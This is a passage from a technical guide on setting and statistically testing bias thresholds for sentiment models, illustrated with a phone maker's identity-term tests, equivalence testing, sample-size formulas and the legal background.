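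Fairness software applies the 0.8 threshold from hiring law far beyond hiring. The toolkit DALEX, for instance, accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 by default, for a model's accuracy and error rates as well as its selection rates. Specialists usually follow a legal figure like this one or allow a difference of up to 10% between groups, according to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lay people judge fairness.

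A conventional threshold takes no work to set, and the people who chose it had no stake in the model under test. But a threshold for ratios of selection rates does not carry over to sentiment scores, because the zero point of a sentiment scale is arbitrary. The messages about the Muslim and the Christian neighbour scored 0.12 and 0.24, a ratio of 0.50, which fails badly. If the company converts the same scores to a scale from 0 to 1, they become 0.56 and 0.62, and the ratio of 0.90 passes. Scores of −0.02 and 0.02 give a ratio of −1, which is meaningless.

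Testers can at least apply the rule to labels, since the share of customers who get a thank-you letter is a rate, but the result depends on which letter they count. Suppose 80% of the "Christian" messages and 66% of the "Muslim" ones get a thank-you letter, and the remaining 20% and 34% get a letter asking what went wrong. The ratio for the thank-you letter is 66 ÷ 80 = 0.83, which passes. The ratio for the other letter is 20 ÷ 34 = 0.59, which fails.

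The four-fifths rule's 20% allowance has no purpose in a counterfactual test. Job applicants from two groups are different people, and a difference in their qualifications may explain a difference in hiring, so the rule triggers an inquiry only when the gap is large. The texts in a counterfactual pair are identical except for the identity term, so only that term can explain a gap in their scores.

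In sentiment analysis itself, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shade a band on their graphs for gaps of up to 3% of the range, which would be 0.06 on the phone maker's scale from −1 to 1. They added the shading only to make the graphs easier to read, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a pass mark. They call the 3% arbitrary and warn that a gap inside the band may still be unacceptable, depending on the application. The band is useful for comparing several models on one graph, but it has no established link to harm.

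### The previous model or a simple baseline

A company that is replacing a model can require the new one to be no more biased than the old one. Running both on the same sentences with the same formula makes the comparison reliable. If there is no old model, the company can compare the new one with a simple model trained on its own labelled messages.

Being less biased than a baseline model can be a very low bar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used simple baseline models that took into account the words in a review but not their order. These were the most biased models in every language, so a developer whose new model is less biased than such a baseline has shown only that a more biased model is possible.

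An average can also stay the same while the errors become more serious, because a few drops from the best score to the worst can affect it as much as many small drops. To see the difference, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made a table for each model, plotting the score for the majority version of each sentence against the score for the minority version. An unbiased model would have all its pairs on the diagonal. The phone maker could make the same table for its old and new models.

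Random variation between training runs can also affect the comparison. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained each model five times and took a majority vote. A company that compares single runs may mistake a lucky run for a real improvement. And if it tolerates an increase of 0.005 at each upgrade because that might be noise, four upgrades can add 0.02 to the gap without any of them failing. Comparison with the old model is therefore useful as a second condition alongside a fixed threshold.

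### The consequence in use

Customers feel the effect of a score only through what the company does with it, so the company can begin there and work back to a threshold. The phone maker thanks everyone whose message scores above 0.15. Suppose it scores a month of real mail and finds 30% of the messages between 0.05 and 0.25, spread evenly. Each 0.01 of score then holds 1.5% of the messages. If an identity term lowers every score by 0.02, the messages that would have scored between 0.15 and 0.17 end up below the cut-off:

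share of messages moved = (0.02 ÷ 0.01) × 1.5% = 3%

The system's owner, the manager who answers for it, decides that a term may change the letter for at most 3 in every 100 messages that contain it. The same calculation in reverse gives the threshold:

largest acceptable gap = (3% ÷ 1.5%) × 0.01 = 0.02

In a month with 500 messages that mention deaf people, up to 15 of the writers would get the wrong letter because of that word. The threshold of 0.05 would have allowed about 37.

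The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the company can check most of them against its own mail:

- The scores are spread evenly near the cut-off. A model that rounds its scores to one decimal place puts no messages at all between 0.15 and 0.17, so the company should count label flips directly instead.
- Messages that mention the group are spread like the rest. If mail about deaf relatives is more often lukewarm, each 0.01 might hold 3% of it, and a gap of 0.02 would move 6%.
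- The term pushes scores in one direction. The size of the push can vary. If a fifth of the messages drop by 0.10 and the others don't move, the average gap is still 0.02 and the share moved is still 3%. But if half of the messages drop by 0.10 and half rise by 0.10, the average gap is zero, while 7.5% of the writers lose their thank-you letter and another 7.5% gain one. The company therefore needs a limit on label flips as well.

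The 3% is still a judgment. The calculation only translates a limit that managers and customers can discuss, in letters, into one that a tester can apply to scores. For another use, or another cut-off, the answer can be very different:

| Use | Messages in each 0.01 of score | What the owner accepts | Largest acceptable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter, cut-off at 0.15 | 1.5% | 3% get the other letter | 0.02 |
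| Choosing a letter, with a cut-off where few messages score | 0.3% | 3% get the other letter | 0.10 |
| Answering a queue of 2,000 messages, lowest score first | 1.5% | A message falls back 120 places | 0.04 |
| Calling back a clinic's patients who score low | 1.5% | 0.3% miss a call | 0.002 |

In the phone maker's queue, a term that raises a message's score by 0.04 lets 6% of the other messages overtake it. If the staff answer 40 messages an hour, the customer who sent it waits three hours longer. Each owner has to say which direction of error does the harm, and for both the phone maker and the clinic it is scores that are too high. The clinic's threshold is smaller than the 0.01 change in score that a harmless word like "left-handed" can cause. A clinic with a threshold that small would do better not to let a sentiment score alone decide who gets a call.

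A threshold of this kind is easy to defend because it is defined by what happens to people, but setting one requires knowing how the model will be used. A company that sells a sentiment model to others doesn't know their cut-offs, so it can only publish the gap for each term and leave the calculation to its customers.

### What affected people accept

The owner who accepts a 3% gap isn't one of the people who receive the wrong letters. Two studies asked lay people to set the limits. Both used a program that rates credit as good or bad, tested on 200 cases from a well-known German data set, so they don't directly show what people would accept from a sentiment model.

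In the first study in *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 who knew nothing about AI. Each spent an hour with software that explained eight measures of fairness. They used a slider to set how much unfairness they would accept, and a measure turned from green to red if the program being tested exceeded that limit.

| Kind of fairness | What the limit applies to | Average limit | Range |
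|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Largest difference between groups, such as women and men | 9.3% | 0–30% |
| Subgroup | The same for combinations, such as young women | 13.0% | 0–32% |
| Individual | Share of inconsistent results, for instance when only the gender changes | 7.6% | 0–30% |

(The participants set the individual limit as a minimum share of consistent results, on average 92.4%.)

The individual limit is the closest to an identity-term test, because one of its two measures counts the decisions that change when only a personal characteristic changes. Most participants accepted some unfairness because they thought perfect fairness was impossible, but a few insisted on it. They disagreed widely, though the paper's table shows two participants who chose the same three limits, while its text states that no two did.

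With so much disagreement, the average is a poor compromise. A program with 7.6% inconsistent results would meet the individual limits of only 6 of the 18 participants. At 5% it would satisfy 11, and at the phone maker's 3% it would satisfy 12. The participants later met in three teams to negotiate which measures to use, and each team combined a group measure with an individual one. They did not negotiate the limits, so whether people can agree on a number remains untested.

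In the second, more detailed study, Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people aged 21 to 76 and analysed the answers of 26. They excluded four who had judged which information the program should use instead of whether its results were fair. The sessions took almost two hours. The participants chose the characteristics they wanted to protect, picked a measure for each and then named the "maximum level of unfairness" they would accept. They did not learn how the program would rate them personally, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them.

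Participants mostly set limits below 6%. The average limit was 6.0% for decisions that change when only the person's age changes, 4.75% for decisions that change when the only difference is whether the person gave a telephone number, and 3.2% for differences in error rates between foreign workers and others. Each average comes from only five or six people. Participants accepted less unfairness when they expected more harm, which supports basing a threshold on consequences. None of them chose to compare plain selection rates, which the four-fifths rule uses.

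Both papers conclude that lay people are stricter than the law, which they take to allow a deviation of 20%. This comparison is unreliable because the four-fifths rule sets a minimum ratio of 0.8 between group rates, not a maximum difference of 20 percentage points. If the most successful group has a rate of 40%, the rule allows a difference of 8 points, which is stricter than the average group limit of 9.3% in the 2025 study. The second study's figures do look strict compared with the 10% convention.

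The samples were small, the participants were mostly young, and a loan matters more than a letter from a phone maker. Participants could also see the program's scores while setting their limits, which may have influenced them. The phone maker could avoid this by asking a panel to set limits before anyone runs the test. Questions about people are easier to answer than questions about scores, so it could ask, "Out of 100 customers who mention a deaf relative, how many may get the wrong letter because of that word?"

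The company then needs a rule for combining the answers. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could take the most common value, though they warn that a popular choice may reflect society's biases. Two values may also tie, as in the 2025 study, where five people set the group limit at 5% and five set it at 10%. A better rule might be to take the largest figure that a clear majority of the panel would accept, and to check that panel members from the affected group are not the ones outvoted.

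### What the law requires

The four-fifths rule has lost much of its official support. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the hiring guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that employers who may be liable for unequal results, whatever their intent, will make decisions by race to even out those results. The guidelines were still in effect at the time, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, plans to rescind its version. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects that the final rule will be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already deleted references to the guidelines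 from its regulations. That change took effect on 31 July and has little practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, has not changed. National Law Review explains that workers and state agencies can still bring cases over hiring procedures with a disproportionate effect. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) points out that the opinion is not a licence to stop monitoring such effects. Former agency leaders dispute the opinion's reasoning. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long held that the ban on disproportionate effects can be enforced without raising constitutional concerns.

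The guidelines don't give the phone maker an acceptable gap for its customer mail. They concern people whom an employer selects or rejects, and they define adverse impact by race, sex and ethnic group. A customer who mentions a deaf neighbour isn't applying for a job, and deafness isn't one of those categories. The guidelines would matter if the company used sentiment scores to sort job applicants' letters. It would then have to compare selection rates among real applicants, which a test that swaps identity terms can't measure.

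The opinion's main objection also has less force against an identity-term test. A tester who swaps "Muslim" for "Christian" is checking whether the same message gets the same treatment, rather than requiring equal results between two groups of people. That is closer to the equal treatment the opinion defends.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, also covers hiring and promotion. Employers who use automated tools for these decisions need an independent bias audit every year and must publish the resulting ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the audit must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but the city's rules set no minimum ratio. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, to examine their data for bias and act against it. The Act sets no number for an acceptable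 gap, and its list of high-risk uses does not include sorting customers' mail.

The phone maker therefore can't take its bias threshold from any of these three sets of rules. A company in a regulated field may have to do a particular calculation, but it will usually still have to decide how large a gap to accept.

### Arriving at one figure

Whether a model passes can depend on the grounds used to set the limit. The next table converts several of the limits into score gaps for the phone maker. It assumes that the company thanks 80% of the writers in the comparison group and that each 0.01-wide band of scores contains 1.5% of the messages. The larger gaps are rough estimates because the scores are unlikely to be spread evenly over so wide a range.

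| Source of the limit | Limit | Equivalent score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, counting thank-you letters | 16 in 100 writers lose the letter | 0.11 |
| 10% convention | 10 in 100 | 0.07 |
| Band in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' graphs | 3% of the scale | 0.06 |
| Average individual limit, 2025 study | 7.6 in 100 | 0.05 |
| Average limit for age, 2026 study | 6 in 100 | 0.04 |
| The owner's decision | 3 in 100 | 0.02 |

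A developer who chose the threshold after seeing a gap of 0.045 could pass or fail the model at will. The company should therefore set the threshold before testing the model and record the reason for it. The best starting point is how a gap in scores would affect customers when the model is in use, because a panel can decide how often that effect is acceptable.

Suppose the panel agrees to the owner's 3 in 100, so the threshold is 0.02. If the old model has a gap of −0.04 for "deaf" and the new one has a gap of −0.03, the new model is better but still fails. If the gap for "Sikh" grows from −0.005 to −0.018, the new model stays within the threshold, but someone should find out before the release why the gap grew. A measured gap this close to the threshold also needs a statistical check, since the true gap may be larger.

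The company should also record the cut-off and the month of mail used in the calculation. If it later raises the cut-off to 0.40, and each 0.01 of score there contains 2.5% of the messages, the same limit of 3 in 100 allows a gap of only 0.012.

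## Deciding whether the model passes

Suppose the phone maker compares "deaf" with "hearing" in 400 pairs of sentences and finds a mean gap of −0.012. This is within the bias threshold of 0.02, which the company derived from the number of customers who would get the wrong letter, but the 400 pairs are only a sample of what customers might write. Another 400 pairs would give a slightly different mean, even if the model always gives the same text the same score. To decide whether the model passes, the company has to judge what it can conclude about the true gap, which is the average over all the sentences the test is supposed to represent.

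### Three questions about one gap

A tester can ask whether there is any gap, whether the gap exceeds the threshold, or whether it is within the threshold. Each question has its own null hypothesis, which the tester assumes is true until the data make it implausible.

| Question | Test | Null hypothesis | Error that the test limits to 5% | Who bears the cost of that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any gap? | Significance test | The gap is zero | Reporting a gap that doesn't exist | The developer, who searches for a fault that isn't there |
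| Does the gap exceed the threshold? | Violation test | The gap is at most 0.02 in either direction | Condemning an acceptable model | The developer, who has to repair or withdraw it |
| Does the gap lie within the threshold? | Equivalence test | The gap is 0.02 or more in one direction | Passing a model with too large a gap | The customers who get the wrong letters |

A test with too little data fails to reject its null hypothesis. A small sample therefore makes it easier for the developer to pass a significance or violation test and harder to pass an equivalence test. A company that tests its own model decides how many sentences to write, so if it had to show only that there was no significant gap, it could pass most easily by writing very few.

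Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the firm should have to prove compliance because it controls the system. Their argument is convincing for a release decision, where the developer can usually write more test sentences. A violation test is better for a regulator who wants to impose a fine, because the regulator should have strong evidence first.

### The same gap with 400 pairs and with 100

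Suppose the 400 score gaps have a standard deviation of 0.08 and are independent of one another. The standard error, which measures how much the mean would typically vary from sample to sample, is

0.08 ÷ √400 = 0.004

and the 90% confidence interval for the true gap is

−0.012 ± 1.645 × 0.004 = −0.019 to −0.005

The mean gap is three standard errors from zero. If there were no true gap, a mean at least this far from zero would occur in only about 0.3% of samples, so the gap is statistically significant.

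The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, a procedure that Schuirmann published in 1987 for comparing generic drugs with the originals. The tester measures how far the mean is from each end of the acceptable range, in standard errors:

distance from −0.02: (−0.012 + 0.02) ÷ 0.004 = 2

distance from +0.02: (0.02 + 0.012) ÷ 0.004 = 8

Both distances must be greater than 1.645, and they are, so the model passes. If only low scores did harm, only the distance from −0.02 would need to be checked. Knopov and Shvai (2026) prove in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that the result is always the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end of the range.

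With only 100 pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the verdicts are reversed:

| Independent pairs | Standard error | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.004 | −0.019 to −0.005 | Significant gap | Passes |
| 100 | 0.008 | −0.025 to 0.001 | No significant gap | Does not pass |

A tester who relied on significance would reject the model after the thorough test and approve it after the superficial one.

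Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample is too small or too variable to reveal one. Fairness researchers still confuse the two. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data are compatible with a gap of zero. The test with 100 pairs would qualify for this certificate, even though its interval extends to −0.025.

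Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, likewise call a language model unbiased if its gender gap isn't significant. They also call it unbiased if the gap is significant but gender explains less than 1% of the variation in scores. This second criterion considers the gap's size, but only relative to the spread of the scores, so it can't replace a comparison with 0.02.

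Passing the equivalence test doesn't mean the gap is zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without testing the entire population.

### Pairs from the same template

The 400 pairs are unlikely to be independent. Suppose they come from 40 templates with 10 pairs each, which differ in the product or the complaint. If the wording of a template makes the model react strongly to "deaf", it will probably do so in all ten pairs. Suppose the gaps of two pairs from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The loss of information is then given by the design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) recommends for language model tests:

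design effect = 1 + correlation × (pairs per template − 1) = 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7

The 400 pairs contain as much information as 400 ÷ 3.7 = 108 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.004 to 0.004 × √3.7 = 0.0077, and the 90% interval becomes −0.025 to 0.001, so the model no longer passes, although its scores are the same.

A tester doesn't need to know the correlation in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for paired scores that takes it from the data:

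standard error = (1 ÷ n) × √(sum over templates of (sum of the template's deviations from the mean gap)²)

Here n is the number of pairs. If the ten deviations in a template have the same sign, the formula adds them before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. Miller's corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and almost twice the uncorrected one on a mathematics test with the same questions in many languages.

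The formula tends to underestimate the error when there are few templates. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, so the example's 40 templates are slightly too few. With only 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false alarms in 8% to 12% of cases.

The correction is necessary because the company cares about its customers' mail, not just these 40 templates. Ignoring this is an error called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates with an old thought experiment. Two experimenters compare people's results on nouns and verbs, each using a different random selection of words. Both find a statistically significant difference, but in opposite directions, because each has measured quirks of the words selected.

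In a study by Seshadri and colleagues, 13 of 40 sentiment templates gave a different result when reworded, which suggests that a bias test's result can depend on how its templates are worded. Their toxicity test had about 75,700 sentences, but 72,000 of them came from a single template, so that template largely determined the overall result.

Pairs can be related through a shared word as well as a shared template, for example when every template uses the same twenty complaints. Shrestha and colleagues account for both with a mixed model, a regression that estimates the gap between groups while letting each template and each word shift the scores. They had only six templates, which is very few for estimating how much templates vary.

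Repeated runs of a language model on the same message aren't independent either. A tester who runs each message ten times should average the ten results and count the average as one result. In one of Miller's examples, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the mean by a third. Further runs can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

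### How many pairs to test

A test can be too small to have much chance of passing a good model. Knopov and Shvai describe an experiment that compared two training methods, with two runs each. The results differed by 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed. With so few runs, it had about a 3% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, each method would have needed 12 runs, even if the two were equally good.

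The phone maker can avoid this by adapting a formula from Huang and Hooker. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs

number of independent pairs = (standard deviation × (1.645 + 0.84) ÷ (threshold − size of the true gap))²

| Size of the true gap | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 140 |
| 0.012 | 620 |
| 0.016 | 2,470 |
| 0.018 | 9,890 |

The formula ignores the farther end of the acceptable range, but both ends matter when the true gap is zero, so that row uses 1.28 instead of 0.84. A model with a true gap of 0.012 passes a test with 400 independent pairs only 64% of the time. A developer whose model is close to the threshold may find it easier to improve the model than to enlarge the test.

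Extra pairs from the same templates add little information. With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of pairs from 40 templates would be equivalent to at most 133 independent pairs (40 ÷ 0.3). To match 620 independent pairs, the company would need about 229 templates with 10 pairs each.

The phone maker's planned test is much smaller, with 30 templates in three wordings each, or 90 pairs for each term. If the standard deviation and correlation are the same as in the example, these pairs give as much precision as 56 independent pairs, and the 90% interval extends 0.018 to either side of the mean. The model would pass only with a measured gap below 0.002. With the company's 200 real messages, it could pass with a measured gap of up to 0.01, if the messages are independent and their scores vary as much as those of the templates. The company therefore needs to write more templates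 before it runs the test.

The company's limit on label flips also requires a large sample. Even if none of 90 independent pairs flipped, the true flip rate could be as high as 3.3%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no flips. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, the company would need at least 99 independent pairs with no flips.

All these intervals assume that the mean of many samples follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, uses Bernstein's inequality instead, which needs no such assumption if the range and variance of the values are known. To show that a measured difference δ between two groups is not zero, a tester needs

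n > (2σ² + 2Cδ ÷ 3γ) × ln(2 ÷ (1 − ρ)) ÷ δ²

where n is the number of examples, σ² their variance, C the highest possible cost of an error, γ the smaller group's share of the examples and ρ the confidence level. Ethayarajh applies this to a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. With equal groups, a maximum cost of 1 and 95% confidence, the tester would need more than 11,903 examples. WinoBias, the largest suitable test set at the time, had 3,160.

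Ethayarajh concludes that such test sets can identify only the most severe bias. But the figure of 11,903 is based on the largest possible variance. If the program is wrong on 10% of the stereotypical sentences and 15% of the others, the same formula gives about 1,570 examples, so WinoBias is large enough. The formula is more useful with a realistic variance estimated from a pilot test.

It is also a cautious method for the phone maker. For the model to pass with a measured gap of −0.012, the 90% interval can extend no more than 0.008 to either side. With a standard deviation of 0.08, the usual calculation requires about 270 independent pairs. Bernstein's inequality requires about 1,100 because it takes into account the largest possible difference between two scores, which is 2.

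### Violation certification and sensitivity screening

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, October 2026) describes separate procedures for proving a violation ("violation certification") and for raising an early alarm ("sensitivity screening"). In both, the auditor decides in advance how large a gap to tolerate and which direction of the gap counts as harmful. The null hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance.

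To certify a violation, the auditor calculates a lower bound that the true gap exceeds with, say, 95% confidence, and checks that this bound is above the tolerance. If the bound is between zero and the tolerance, there is a gap, but the data don't prove that it is too large. With the phone maker's 400 independent pairs, the lower bound is 0.012 − 1.645 × 0.004 = 0.005, which doesn't prove a violation. A measured gap above about 0.027 would prove one, a gap below about 0.013 would pass the equivalence test, and a gap in between would do neither.

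Screening is for cases where missing a harmful gap is worse than raising a false alarm. Tang and colleagues split each group's data at random into two halves, then add the difference between the halves to the distance between the group's estimated gap and the tolerance. The distance counts only if the estimated gap is clearly above the tolerance. Since both halves come from the same group, the difference between them is pure noise, and it triggers an alert for about 5% of harmless groups, however much data the auditor collects.

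The researchers simulated audits of 26 groups with 1,000 observations in total and a tolerance of 0.25. When every group's true gap was exactly 0.25, certification wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of the audits, and the more sensitive of two screening methods did so in 90%. When half of the groups had a gap of 0.50, screening flagged 58% of them and certification flagged 19%. On average, 16% of the groups flagged by screening were false alarms, compared with 4% for certification.

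Tang and colleagues also analysed COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. Among defendants it rated high-risk, a larger share of African Americans than of white people reoffended, and the lower bound for this difference was 2.5 percentage points at the 90% level. That is a certified violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3 points, although the true difference could still be larger than 3 points.

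A developer can therefore use the framework to fail a model but not to pass one. Tang and colleagues say it is still difficult to construct a powerful screening method with the hypotheses reversed. A developer who already runs equivalence tests can get a simpler early warning by listing all terms whose 90% interval extends beyond the threshold.

### Equivalence tests in insurance and health care

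Huang and Hooker used equivalence tests on car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher, in up to 923 postal areas. After adjusting for local risk and for location in Chicago, the researchers compared areas where at least half of the residents were not white with the other areas. Their procedure has three possible verdicts, which suit the phone maker as well:

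| 90% interval | Verdict | What the phone maker would do |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely inside the acceptable range | Pass | Release the model if it meets the other requirements |
| Entirely outside it | Fail | Repair or replace the model |
| Partly inside and partly outside | Insufficient information | Hold the release and test more sentences |

An insurer passed if the ratio of its prices between the two kinds of area was between 0.80 and 1.25 and the difference was at most $18.51 a year, or 5% of the average premium. All 34 insurers failed, with differences of $34 to $158, but some failed only the dollar limit. For the insurer with the smallest difference, the interval for the ratio was about 1.08 to 1.11, well within the limit of 1.25. The estimate was precise enough to judge against either limit, so this insurer's result depended on the choice of threshold.

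The researchers present the results as an illustration, not as a finding that any company discriminated. They had only standard quotes, and the insurers may have had legitimate reasons, not shown in the public data, for some of the differences.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports a similar test in health care. In prior authorisation, an American insurer checks that a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Anterior's software recommends either approving a request or passing it to a person. The paper is the company's account of its own system.

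The company compared the software's recommendations with those of trained nurses in 7,166 cases. It accepted a difference in error rates of up to 5 percentage points and used 95% intervals, which make the test slightly stricter than 90% intervals would.

| Comparison | Cases | Difference in error rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | −0.5 | −1.7 to 0.7 |
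| Low and high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | +0.1 | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | −0.6 | −4.8 to 3.7 |

All four intervals lie within 5 points, but the company calls the result for race inconclusive because it is based on few cases and its interval extended beyond 5 points after adjustment for the type of treatment and other characteristics. This is a good way to report an uncertain result.

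The threshold is less convincing. The software's error rate is only about 6%, so it could be wrong in 6% of one group's cases and 10% of another's and still pass, given enough data. The error rate also combines wrong approvals with unnecessary referrals to a person. If one group had more wrong approvals and the other had more unnecessary referrals, their error rates could be equal even though the second group waited longer for treatment.

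### Many groups at once

The phone maker compares 15 terms with the five default terms. Because all 15 have to pass, it doesn't need to make the individual tests stricter. A model that treats one term badly can pass as a whole only if that term passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Knopov and Shvai rely on the same principle for the two halves of a single equivalence test.

A good model has 15 chances to fail, one for each term. If each term has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all 15 pass in only 0.8¹⁵ = 3.5% of tests. For an 80% chance that all 15 pass, each term needs a 98.5% chance. If the true gap is 0.012 for every term, that takes about 1,460 independent pairs per term, compared with 620 for an 80% chance per term. In practice, the terms share sentences, so their results are correlated and somewhat fewer pairs are needed.

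If the company instead wants to announce which terms have a violation, it does need to correct for multiple testing. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level and every true gap exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly reporting at least one violation is 54%. The software library *evalci* (2026), which compares language models, offers two common corrections: Holm's method, which limits the chance of reporting any false violations, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the average share of reported violations that are false.

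The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts with a p-value for each term, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true gap is at the threshold. The tester sorts the 15 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 ÷ 15, the second with 2 × 0.10 ÷ 15 and so on, which keeps the share of false flags at 10%. The tester then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and flags that term and every term with a smaller p-value. Tang and colleagues prove that this works for groups that don't overlap, so it is only approximate for terms tested in the same sentences.

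*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) accepts this looser limit for flags because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. But a correction that makes violations harder to prove must never make it easier for the model to pass, so a term that isn't flagged still needs its own equivalence test.

### Small groups and repeated tests

A tester can write as many template sentences about a small group as about a large one, but the company may receive only 30 real messages a year that mention Sikhs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals, which rely on averages roughly following a bell curve (the central limit theorem, or CLT), are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. Combining Sikhs with other religious minorities could hide a gap that affects only Sikhs, so it is better to swap "Sikh" into suitable messages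 about other groups. If the interval is still too wide, the verdict for real mail is "insufficient information", regardless of the template results.

Huang and Hooker insist that testers make all their choices before looking at the data. The phone maker has already fixed the threshold and the formulas, but it still has to choose the confidence level, the sentences and how to allow for shared templates. It can use a small pilot test to estimate the standard deviation and the correlation. Pilots often underestimate the variation, so Knopov and Shvai suggest planning with a value near the upper end of the pilot's estimate.

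The company should also decide in advance what to do after an inconclusive result. If it adds test sentences and checks the interval again each time, the model gets several chances to pass by luck. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a method for auditors who collect data step by step. A simpler rule is to allow one extension of a fixed size and require a stricter significance level, such as 2.5%, at both stages. Without such a rule, a model whose gap is exactly at the threshold could have up to a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so the company should record every attempt.

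## What a passed test does and does not show

Suppose the phone maker writes more templates, and all 15 terms pass their equivalence tests on both the templates and the real messages. These results wouldn't justify announcing that the model is free of bias, and neither would a larger test. They would support a narrower claim, which the company has to word carefully.

### The case against "free of bias"

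The argument against the announcement has four steps:

1. There is no end to the groups a text can mention or to the ways of mentioning them, and a test covers only some.
2. Bias figures answer different questions, so a model can pass by one and fail by another.
3. The result depends on the texts in the test.
4. Swapping the people a text mentions doesn't show how well the model reads texts by different authors.

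A passed test supports conclusions about untested wordings better than about untested groups. If a phone maker draws its test messages at random from last year's mail, the confidence interval for the average gap in scores between identity terms applies to all of that mail, including wordings it never tested. But nobody can draw identity terms at random from a complete list of groups, so good results for 20 terms give no confidence interval for another term.

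A model's results for one group can differ from its results for all the others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) put seven groups into each of 421 sentence patterns from HateCheck, a published test for hate speech detection, and had four language models label the sentences in September 2026. On HateCheck as a whole, all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.2%, compared with an average of about 0.9% of the same sentences about the other groups. Its average over all seven groups was about 2%, which looks harmless. DeepSeek Flash missed 4.4 percentage points more of the sentences about women and had no clear gap for any other group, so a tester who had left women off the list would probably have passed it.

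Different bias measures can give different results for the same model, as Czarnowska and colleagues found when they applied several formulas to the same sentiment models. A change that improves one measure can also worsen another. Garg and colleagues replaced a list of identity terms with a placeholder, which cut a toxicity classifier's counterfactual gap for those terms to zero. But the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments it recognised rose from 0.082 to 0.114. A less drastic change in the same study improved both measures, so this result is a reason to require several measures rather than to distrust them all.

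Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works with Amazon, has described how Amazon handles step 3. In 2022 the company began publishing service cards, short documents about the uses and limits of its AI services. In *Service Cards and ML Governance with Michael Kearns*, a TWIML AI podcast interview, he said the cards give a figure for the worst-served group without naming the group, partly because which group that is depends on the data. In speech recognition, he said, both the best-served and the worst-served group can change completely from one collection of recordings to another, though he gave no figures. This variation is a better reason to name both the group and the dataset than to omit both.

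Wang and Song measured a similar effect in text. Some groups seemed to get more false alarms than others on HateCheck, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared only sentences that exist for all seven groups. The difference came mainly from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use for themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

Step 4 is the easiest to accept, since models that treated names almost alike still rated African American English as less professional. The remedy is a separate test, which for the phone maker would use messages by real writers from each group, with sentiment labels from human readers. *Responsible AI in the wild*, by Kearns and his colleague Aaron Roth in Amazon Science, describes an equivalent test for speech recognition, in which Amazon collects recordings from many ordinary speakers with different accents,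 transcribes every word and compares the error rates.

The four steps rule out the announcement, but they don't show that the model is biased or that the test was a waste of time.

### What a limited claim is worth

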